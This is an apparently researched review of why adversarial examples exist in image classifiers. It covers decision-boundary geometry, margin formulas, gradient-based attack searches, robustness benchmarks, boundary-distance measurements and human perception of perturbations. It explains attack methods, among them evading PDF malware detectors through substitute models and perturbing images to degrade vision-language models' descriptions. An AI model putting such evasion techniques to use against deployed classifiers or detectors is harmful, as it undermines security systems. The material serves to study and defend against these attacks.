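# Why adversarial examples exist: decision boundaries, sparse data and the competing explanations

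## Image classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a classifier labels it differently, though a person would not. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, then gives it an absurd label after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see. Two research groups described the effect in 2013, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

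### Images as points in a space

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, have 32 × 32 pixels, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Networks for ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An image is then a point in a space with 3,072 or 150,528 axes. Every point in the unit cube of that space is also an image, though nearly all of them look like television static.

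Natural images take up very little of this space. Many accounts of adversarial examples assume that natural images lie near a *data manifold*, a set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions. Their method tends to underestimate, so the true number may be higher. The *codimension* is the number of dimensions in the surrounding space minus the number in the manifold. It is one for the sheet of paper and, on this estimate, roughly 3,050 for a CIFAR-10 class.

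A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) describes how this divides the input space into regions in which every point gets the same label. Where the regions of classes i and j meet, the difference between their scores, F(z) = f_i(z) − f_j(z), is zero. The *decision boundary* is the set of all inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, so a tiny step across it changes the label. It has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it is a curve in a plane and a 3,071-dimensional surface for CIFAR-10. The *margin* of an input is its distance to the nearest part of the boundary.

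Two definitions of distance are in common use. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of a change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, the ℓ∞ length is 0.031 and the ℓ2 length is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. If only one value changes, from 0 to 1, both lengths are 1. This second change is smaller than the first in ℓ2 but about 32 times as large in ℓ∞. Any claim about "small" changes therefore needs a norm and a *perturbation budget* ε, the largest change an attacker may make in that norm. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞.

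### The margin of a linear classifier

The margin has an exact formula for a linear classifier. With two classes, the classifier computes a score g(x) = w·x + b by multiplying each pixel value by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. The sign of the score determines the class, so the boundary is the set of images where g(x) = 0.

To reach the boundary from x, an attacker must add a change r such that w·(x + r) + b = 0, which rearranges to w·r = −(w·x + b). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a change of a given length can achieve: |w·r| is never more than ‖w‖ ‖r‖, where the double bars stand for ℓ2 length. Hence ‖r‖ must be at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. A change reaches that minimum when it points along w, at right angles to the boundary. The margin is

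|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A classifier with weights w = (3, 4) and b = −2 gives the two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.25) a score of 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.06, −0.08). It takes the image to (0.44, 0.17), where the score is 1.32 + 0.68 − 2 = 0, and any further step in the same direction flips the label. A change of the same length in another direction may not change the score. For example, adding (0.08, −0.06) leaves it at 0.5. Doubling both w and b doubles the score but leaves the margin at 0.1, so a high score is not by itself evidence that the boundary is far away.

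The decision boundary of a neural network is curved, and no such formula gives the distance to it. Fawzi and colleagues note that the shortest change that leads to a new label still meets the boundary at a right angle, but finding that change requires a search.

### How a search finds a perturbation

The search relies on the gradient, which lists how fast a score rises or falls as each pixel value increases. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that favours a wrong answer, and repeats from the new image. A linear classifier's gradient is w at every image, so the direction stays the same throughout, but a network's gradient changes as the image changes.

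There are two versions of the problem, and they measure different things. In the first, the attacker wants the smallest change that produces an error. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed this as minimising the ℓ2 length of the change r, provided that the network gives x + r a chosen label l and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label l (a number that is high when the network gives that label little support), adjusting the weight until the network assigned label l. This search can overestimate the margin but not underestimate it, because it may miss a smaller change that would also work.

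In the second version, the attacker fixes the budget first, then looks for the change within it that most raises the loss on the correct label. If a step goes outside the budget, the procedure moves the image back to the edge. Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave a practical reason for this choice in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted in 2017). A small shift in the decision threshold can easily stop a sample that has only just crossed the boundary, so a sensible attacker goes as far into the wrong region as the budget allows. For problems with more than two classes, *Wild Patterns* (2017) also separates attacks that succeed with any wrong label from attacks that aim for a particular one.

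Searches of the second type give the standard measure of resistance, *robust accuracy*, which is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since an untried attack may succeed on more images.

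### The two discoveries of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues were studying what the units inside a network respond to. They expected a network that recognises objects well to be stable under tiny changes, because a tiny change cannot turn one object into another. But on every network they tried, they found for each sample an altered image that was hard to tell from the original and that the network mislabelled. The networks included several small ones for MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network. AlexNet labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich".

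Random noise reduced accuracy far less. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some digits. A person could hardly read them, but accuracy was still 51%. The perturbations they had chosen were about sixteen times smaller on average and reduced accuracy to zero.

They also found that adversarial examples *transfer*, meaning that an example made for one model often causes errors in another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves with no images in common and trained networks on each. Perturbations made for one network, at the smallest size that worked, had a weak effect on a network of the same design trained on the other half, causing 5.9% errors against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, errors in the second network rose to 43%, while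 noise of that size caused 2.7%. The direction of the perturbation therefore transferred much better than its exact length. This result is hard to explain by accidents of one network's training, since the two networks shared no training images.

Biggio and colleagues came from computer security, where spammers, for example, rewrite emails until the filter lets them through. In their digit example, they altered a "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7". They limited the total change in grey level but did not require it to be invisible. Their main test used detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can freely add to a PDF but cannot easily delete parts without breaking it, so the search could only raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get past a linear detector almost every time. Attackers who knew neither the detector's weights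 nor its training data trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real detector, designed their attack against the substitute, and did only slightly worse.

An attack may fail because its search is weak rather than because the classifier is strong. In experiments by Biggio and colleagues, small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other detectors. The networks' scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled where it began. Adding a term that pulled the malicious files towards legitimate ones got the search moving again.

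### High accuracy beside nearby errors

In the split-half experiment, each network mislabelled only about 2% of the ordinary test digits, but the search found an error close to every test digit, including the 98% that the network had got right. It is puzzling that a network can learn what a "3" is well enough to recognise thousands it has never seen, yet still mislabel images very close to nearly all of them.

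High test accuracy is compatible with the existence of adversarial examples, because test accuracy is an average over images drawn from the same source as the training images and does not measure errors on points that the source never produces. An explanation of adversarial examples has to show how errors can be so rare among the images drawn and yet lie so close to every one of them.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an image, and suggested that the set of them is "dense (much like the rational numbers)". There are fractions arbitrarily close to any number, yet a number picked at random from the number line has zero probability of being a fraction. Errors distributed this way through image space would almost never appear in a test set but would lie close to every image in it. They presented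 this as a possibility and said that they had no deep understanding of how often such errors occur.

The guess that adversarial examples are rare fits the noise experiment well, but they cannot literally be dense in the way that fractions are dense on the number line. A network's scores vary continuously with the pixel values, so if the correct class leads by any amount, a small enough change to the image cannot close the gap. Every correctly classified image that is not exactly on the boundary is therefore surrounded by a small ball of images without errors. By the same argument, an adversarial example that has crossed the boundary is surrounded by a small ball of errors, so adversarial examples take up some volume, whereas fractions take up no length on the line. "Dense" has to mean "close by the standards of human vision", and how close must be measured.

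Later evidence also counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in separate pockets. Fawzi and colleagues (2017) took 1,000 pairs of points to which an ImageNet network gave the same label, each pairing an ordinary image with an image of something else that had been perturbed into that class. In every case they found a continuous path between the two along which the label never changed. They used a heuristic search on one network, but the result suggests that adversarial examples lie in the same large region as the normal members of the class, and that this region reaches close to images of other things. Within a year of the original guess, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, two of whom had co-written the paper that proposed it, had already offered a different explanation. They argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the main cause is the largely linear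 behaviour of networks.

### Where robustness stands in 2026

The main defence is *adversarial training*, which means training the model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss, so that it learns to answer correctly around each example. This works only partly and has drawbacks. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, publicly ranks defended networks by how well they withstand AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A network's score drops if anyone finds a more effective attack on it.

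An ordinary network in their table classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.00% at the 8/255 budget. The best defended network now on RobustBench dates from 2024 and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. A higher figure, 75.28%, is cited for a network called MeanSparse, but a stronger attack has since reduced it to 73.10%. In a late-2020 edition of the ranking, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the top network had 65.87% and an adversarially trained network from 2018 had 44.04%. Robust accuracy has therefore improved substantially, but for about one test image in five, the best network still classifies the original correctly and misclassifies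 some version of it within the budget.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended networks with undefended ones. When matched with undefended networks of exactly the same architecture, the defended networks were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget.

The weakness first seen in digit classifiers also appears in vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in free text rather than choosing from a short list of classes. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 what was in an image, and found that small perturbations degraded the descriptions from all three. These models are fairly small and much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026, and the attack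 needed full access to their internals.

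## How close ordinary images lie to a decision boundary

Researchers often write that adversarial examples lie near the decision boundary. This claim can mean three things, and only one of them describes a discovery about neural networks.

*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) defines the adversarial perturbation as the shortest change to an image that reaches the decision boundary. An attack that looks for this change ends at the boundary by definition, even if the boundary is very far from the original image, so ending there is not evidence of a weakness in the network.

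Whether the original image lies close to the boundary is a separate question. Some theorems prove that a degree of closeness is unavoidable for certain kinds of data, but the distance for a particular trained network can only be found by measuring it.

An attack that maximises the loss within a fixed budget need not end near the boundary, because the loss can keep rising after the label changes. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) gives an example from a network that distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10. For one photograph of a ship, the nearest boundary point found was 0.178 away in ℓ2. An attack that pushed the same photograph towards "plane" within a budget of 0.5 moved it 0.494. The two directions differed by 12.7 degrees, so if the boundary is roughly flat there, the attacked image lies about 0.3 beyond it, further than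 the original was on its own side. The images immediately around one that has only just crossed the boundary include some with each label, but around an image well past it they may all have the wrong label.

For the same network, the nearest boundary point found for another image was 2.14 away, so an attack with a budget of 0.5 would probably find no adversarial example. Attacking with a single budget is therefore a poor way to estimate how far individual images lie from the boundary. The network was small, took 200 wavelet coefficients (a compressed description of the image) as input instead of pixels, and classified only 84% of test images correctly, so these distances do not carry over to other networks.

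### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

A boundary can pass very close to an image and still be hard to hit by accident. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance ρ, and let n be the unit vector pointing straight at it. A step of length t along any unit vector u moves the image t(u·n) closer to the boundary, so the image crosses when t(u·n) exceeds ρ. If u = n, a step just longer than ρ is enough.

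If u is random, its squared components along the d axes of the space add up to 1. No axis is special, so each squared component averages 1/d, and the same holds for the component along n. The typical size of u·n is therefore 1/√d, and the step needed to cross is about

t ≈ ρ / (1/√d) = ρ√d.

√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and about 388 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image (d = 150,528). Half of all random directions point away from the boundary, so no step in those directions crosses it.

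Suppose an image lies a distance ρ (its margin) from a flat decision boundary with unit normal n, and we move it in a random direction u in d dimensions. When d is large, u·n follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d, which gives the chance of crossing the boundary. A step of length ρ√d crosses about 16% of the time. In the CIFAR-10 space, a step of ten times the margin, which is very large by an attacker's standards, crosses fewer than two times in 100 million.

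The difference is also large when measured in brightness. If the margin is 0.1, a chosen change of that length, spread evenly over 3,072 values, alters each by 0.0018, which is less than half a step on the 255-step brightness scale. Random noise needs a length of about 5.5, which alters each value by about 0.1, or 25 steps. The noise experiment of Szegedy and colleagues is consistent with these estimates. Their digits had 784 pixels, so √d is 28, and noise about sixteen times as large as their chosen perturbations still left about half the digits correctly labelled.

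An attack falls between these two extremes if the attacker can search freely, but only within the subspace spanned by m random directions. The part of n that lies in that subspace has length about √(m/d), so the nearest boundary point the attacker can reach is about ρ√(d/m) away. This distance matches the random case when m = 1 and the worst case when m = d. In the CIFAR-10 space, it is about 8ρ when m = 50. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) calls this a semi-random regime and proves bounds for nonlinear classifiers that also range from the random case to the worst case. The bounds depend on how strongly the boundary curves, so the flat calculation is a reasonable guide only where curvature is small.

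### Early measurements of regions and curvature

In 2017 and 2018, Fawzi and colleagues studied whether boundaries are flat and whether each class occupies one region or many, using networks that are now old. Besides the pairs of ordinary and perturbed images already described, they tested pairs of ordinary images and pairs in which one image was random static, perturbed until the network assigned it to the class. They found a path connecting the two images in all of these cases too.

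The method started with the straight line between two images of the same class. If the line left the class's region, the method moved the line's midpoint back into the region by the smallest change it could find, then repeated the procedure on each half. The resulting paths had ten intermediate points on average but were only about 0.01% longer than the straight line. For a path with a single bend in the middle, that is a sideways detour of about 0.7% of the line's length. So where a straight line between two images of a class crosses into another class, a very small sideways step is usually enough to return to the original class.

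The classification regions are connected but not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually lost it. Similarly, in Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's ship-and-plane network, 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified test images of ships stayed within the "ship" region.

Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature in two small networks, LeNet and NiN. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they took the nearest boundary point they could find and calculated how sharply the boundary bent there along each of its principal directions. These are perpendicular directions chosen so that the first has the strongest bending, the next has the strongest that remains, and so on. The boundary was almost flat along most directions and curved noticeably along only a few.

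Different images shared many of the curved directions. In the 2017 version of the work, Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 most strongly shared directions and measured what fraction of the length of various changes lay within them. For random noise the fraction was 0.25, which matches the chance level of √(200/3072). For adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN, so 6.5% of the dimensions held 41% and 36% of the squared length. For the difference between two random images it was only about 0.1. The boundary is therefore easiest to reach along a small set of directions in which ordinary images differ little from one another.

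Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) dispute the curvature formula used in this work. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, they tested it on spheres, where the correct curvature is one divided by the radius, and got errors of several orders of magnitude. The formula as printed omits a step that scales the gradient to length 1. They also reject a variant that includes this step, but its errors in their test are exactly what one false zero among otherwise correct values would produce, and one false zero among 3,072 values hardly matters. If the original calculations did scale the gradient, the objection does not undermine the finding that the boundaries are mostly flat.

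### Fifty directions from each image

The nearest boundary point doesn't show whether the boundary is close to an image in one direction or in many. To find out, Paiton and colleagues studied two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly.

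For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They then searched for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50 for each image. If the boundary were a single flat sheet, the second search would fail, because any change at right angles to the first would run parallel to the sheet and never meet it. A second close crossing means that the boundary bends or that another piece of it lies nearby.

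They report accuracy at several ℓ2 distances along the first ten directions. Dividing those figures by each network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the number of the 100 test images whose boundary the search had reached by each distance:

| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary network, first direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
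|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, nearly half the images lie within 0.1 of a boundary, and all but two lie within 0.25. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by little more than one brightness step. In the tenth direction, 89 images still have a boundary within 0.25, so that direction is not much worse for an attacker than the first. The distance grew sub-linearly over all 50 directions, with most of the growth in the first few. In the ordinary network, the changes became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction.

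These are distances along 50 chosen axes, and the boundary might be further away in directions between them. Paiton and colleagues therefore drew 100 random directions within the space spanned by the axes, for each image and each number of axes, and found the boundary along each by binary search. The distances rose smoothly as they added axes, and the boundary was seldom much further away between the axes than along them. The sampling added little error. For one image in the ordinary network, the average distance over 100 directions in the 50-dimensional space was 0.0933, and repeating the draw changed it by less than 1%.

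The averages leave out directions in which the boundary lay outside the permitted range of pixel values. These made up as many as 60% of directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. Distant crossings are more likely than near ones to fall outside the range, so the averages may be somewhat too low.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets, an idea Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, and do not come from sharp spikes in the boundary. Their measurements support this within the spaces they searched. But 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions, and a random change has only about 13% of its length within them. A network can therefore have a boundary close by in 50 directions and still withstand a lot of random noise. It should withstand less than the factor of 55 implies, because that figure assumes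 a single flat boundary.

### What adversarial training changes

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 learned from images perturbed by up to 0.5 in ℓ2. The search found no boundary within that distance for 72 of the 100 test images, whereas in the ordinary network it found one for every image. The median distance to the nearest boundary was between 0.5 and 1, compared with between 0.1 and 0.25 in the ordinary network. The improvement was largest at short distances, and within a distance of 2 the search found a boundary for 97 images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.25% to 90.83%.

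Adversarial training also flattened the boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images. They used versions of the networks built from smooth functions, because the usual piecewise-linear ones have no well-defined curvature at their corners. In the ordinary network, the boundary curved more near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and more within the directions found by the search than within random ones. Adversarial training reduced the curvature in both places, though the effect was weaker in random directions. It also made the neighbouring wrong labels more evenly spread for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50, but less evenly spread for birds and ships. In the larger network, they became more evenly spread for only six classes.

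The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design did. Images were almost equally far from the boundaries of the two ordinary networks. The distances differed moderately between the two adversarially trained networks, and were greater for the larger one. Because distance and curvature changed together, we can't tell from this comparison whether flattening the boundary moves it away from the images.

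### How far the measurements can be trusted

The distance found by an attack is an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary, since the search can miss a smaller change. A better search could only shorten these distances, which would strengthen the claim that ordinary images lie close to a boundary. The possible overestimate matters more for adversarially trained networks, because part of their apparent gain in distance could come from the search working less well on them.

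A linear approximation estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the correct class's lead by the length of the gradient, as in the formula for a linear classifier. In the network that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied, this underestimated the distance by a factor of 20 or more for some images. The direction of the gradient was a better guide. When they moved images in that direction until the label changed, the distance averaged only 1.06 times the distance to the nearest boundary point they knew of, though 7% of images left the permitted pixel range first.

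The search for the 50 directions was also greedy, meaning it took the best direction available at each step. Because each new direction had to be at right angles to all those before it, a different first choice could lead to a different set, perhaps with shorter distances overall. The search stopped at 50 because continuing would have taken too much computation, so there could be many more close directions.

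When Paiton and colleagues repeated the experiment on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the distances to the boundary were far greater, though they describe the findings as largely consistent with those for CIFAR-10. At a distance of 1, well past the point where every CIFAR-10 image had crossed the boundary, the ordinary MNIST network still classified most digits correctly along the third and later directions. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Digits consist mostly of pure black and white, so many changes soon push a pixel out of range. In a six-dimensional space around a digit, the boundary lay outside the permitted range about 90% of the time. The experiments therefore show a boundary that is close in dozens of directions only for CIFAR-10 networks, and they did not include images as large as those in ImageNet.

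### The amount of boundary near the data

An image's distance from the decision boundary does not determine how much boundary area there is nearby. A single smooth sheet could pass close to every image and still have little total area, while a crumpled one could have a large area and be far from most images. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the area from the share of points that lie near the boundary.

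Their method uses a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. The points within a small distance ε of a surface form a layer 2ε thick, so the layer's volume is about 2ε times the area of the surface. To estimate that volume, they draw 100,000 random points from a region and count how many have an adversarial example within ε. An attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the count gives a lower bound on the volume, just as an attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

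Burfitt and colleagues sampled small boxes around the training images and varied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In convolutional networks, the type usually used for images, the volume of boundary near the training data was lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. The networks were small, and the attack was a single gradient step, which the researchers found unreliable far from the training data. The result suggests that more accurate convolutional networks have less boundary around the training data, but it does not show that individual images lie farther from the boundary.

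In one of their preliminary measurements, the two most similar CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.22 in ℓ∞, about seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. A boundary halfway between them would leave each a margin of 0.11. An ordinary network that can be fooled on every test image by changes of at most 8/255 therefore has its boundary much closer to the images than the spacing between classes requires.

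### Close in pixels, far apart in features

The boundary can look much farther away when distance is measured inside the network. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) measured distances in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, where 64 numbers describe each image. Only a linear step separates that layer from the class scores, so the boundaries there are flat and distances can be calculated exactly.

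For the first test image, a cat, the nearest boundary in this layer was 2.546 away. The network also labelled all 437 training images and 69 other test images within that distance "cat". In pixel space, by contrast, the boundary is usually much closer to an image than other images are. Yousefzadeh constructed an image to land on the nearest boundary point in the hidden layer. It looked very different from the original cat, although much smaller pixel changes can alter the label. A small pixel change in the right direction can therefore cause a large change in the features.

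Another test image lay 2.494 from the nearest boundary in this layer, while an adversarial version of it lay 0.0001 away. Yousefzadeh proposes treating such closeness as a warning sign. But an adversarial image ends up that close when the attack stops as soon as the label changes, and an attack that used the rest of its perturbation budget to move further past the boundary could avoid the warning.

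## Why people do not notice the perturbation

Researchers often describe an adversarial image as "visually indistinguishable" from the original. This can mean that people cannot tell the two apart side by side, that people who see only the altered image cannot tell whether it has been altered, or merely that people give both images the same label. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) notes that the definition of an adversarial example does not require it to be imperceptible. An image with obvious speckle qualifies if people still call it a cat and the network does not.

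### How large a change of 8/255 is

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Two images of random static are typically about 22.6 apart, which is thirteen times that length. This is because two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so the squared distance over an image's 3,072 values averages 512, the figure Salvatore and colleagues use for scale, and the square root of 512 is about 22.6.

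A change with a small ℓ2 length can still be easy to see. Turning one black pixel white on a dark background leaves a visible dot, yet it changes only three values by 1 each, for a length of √3, or about 1.73. The full 8/255 perturbation has almost exactly the same length, but it is spread thinly over the whole image.

Some perturbations are too small even to save in an ordinary image file. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a well-known photograph of a panda, which a network labels "gibbon" after each pixel value changes by less than one brightness step. The eye also resolves fine detail well only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field, and its resolution falls steadily further out, so a person looking at the middle of a large image may miss fine changes near the edge. The perturbation often has no recognisable shape either. People see no meaningful structure in the panda's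 perturbation, for example, even when it is magnified.

In larger images, the change can be even smaller relative to the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, for random, untrained networks under certain conditions, an input x with d values has an adversarial example at an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d.

### What people detect when they look for it

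People who know what to look for can often see a change of 8/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people examples of altered and unaltered bird photographs, then asked them to judge 50 more. They flagged over 80% of the images altered by 8/255 and most of those altered by 4/255, but almost always missed a change of 1/255.

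Four in five of the photographs were altered, so a participant who always answered "altered" would have caught every perturbation. The 80% figure therefore means little without the rate of false alarms. The difference between budgets is still informative, because participants who were guessing "altered" would have flagged the 1/255 images just as often.

A change of 1/255 still cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on these birds from 73.72% to 0.15%. Undefended networks therefore fail on changes that people do not notice. Fooling defended networks usually requires larger changes, and *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that reliable attacks on them leave visible artefacts.

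Detection rates vary widely between studies. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), people judging pairs of face photographs did no better than guessing at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

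The second of these papers also compared four attacks at the same budget of 16 steps. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because participants had to pick half the images, these rates show only which attacks were more visible than others, not how often people would notice each one. The budget cannot explain the differences in visibility, since it was the same for all four attacks.

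### Small norms and perceptual sameness

A change can have a large norm and still go unnoticed by a viewer. In a 224 × 224 image that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel to the left turns one column of 224 pixels from black to white. With three color channels, 672 values change by 1. The ℓ2 length of this change is √672, or about 25.9, more than twice the 12.2 from changing every value in the image by 8/255. The ℓ∞ length is 1, the largest possible. Yet the edge has moved by less than half a percent of the image's width, and few people would notice unless the two versions alternated on a screen.

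A small edit in the right place can also change the label a person gives. A thin white bar, eight pixels long, across the top of a handwritten "1" can turn it into a "7". In an MNIST image, this edit has an ℓ2 length of √8, or about 2.8. Raising all 784 pixels by 0.1 has the same length but only makes the digit look slightly faded.

Heavier alterations can change the label people give an image. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) showed altered digits to 349 people, who named the original digit 90% of the time when the distortion was below 14.29% and 71% of the time when it was above that level.

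A norm budget limits the size of a perturbation, as a proxy for whether people would see a difference. It is easy to compute, but it excludes many changes that people would ignore and, if it is large enough, allows some that alter what they see. A network can be robust to every perturbation within the budget and still fail on a harmless shift that exceeds it.

### Perturbations that bias people's choices

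Perturbations made for networks can also affect people somewhat. Elsayed and colleagues added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring of the eye, then designed perturbations to fool all ten at once. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short visual processing. The participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each pixel could change by at most 32 brightness steps, which is large enough to see but too small to change the label for someone with time to look.

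To check whether the perturbations simply made the images harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also added upside-down versions of them to the photographs. The flipped versions had the same size and texture but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones, by 4 to 9 percentage points in a later analysis (95% confidence interval). In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "dog" and "cat" for an airplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance, which general damage to the image would not explain.

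In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used budgets of 2 to 16 steps. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw pairs of images made from the same photograph, for example one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose the image that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. A preference for the sharper or less distorted image could not explain the results, because participants' choices between the same two images depended on the question.

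Across all budgets, people agreed with the networks about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At a budget of 2 steps, they agreed on 52% of trials, about 2 points above chance, while a network that had played no part in making the perturbations agreed on 85.3%, about 35 points above chance. The task was also designed to expose weak influences, since neither image showed a cat or a truck. When people classified single images instead, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

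Other apparent agreement between people and networks may come from how the experiment is set up. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often anticipate the labels machines gave to adversarial images, including patterns of static and collages. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers. They suggest that participants had made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This is less of a problem for the paired-image experiment, where both images came from one photograph and only the perturbations differed.

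### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Perturbations made with an adversarially trained network affect people much more than those made with an ordinary network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested 119 people on nine animal categories, showing each image for 200 milliseconds. They made the perturbations with several versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from a network trained to resist changes of length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

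A budget of 30 is under a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (about 130), and random noise of length 30 does not stop people recognising objects. But it is ten times the budget used in training. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by about 20 brightness steps, two and a half times as much as 8/255. An image that most people assign to a new category is also no longer an adversarial example by definition, because the human label has changed. The experiment therefore shows that fairly small changes can alter what people see, but it does not show that people misread images at the budgets where ordinary networks fail.

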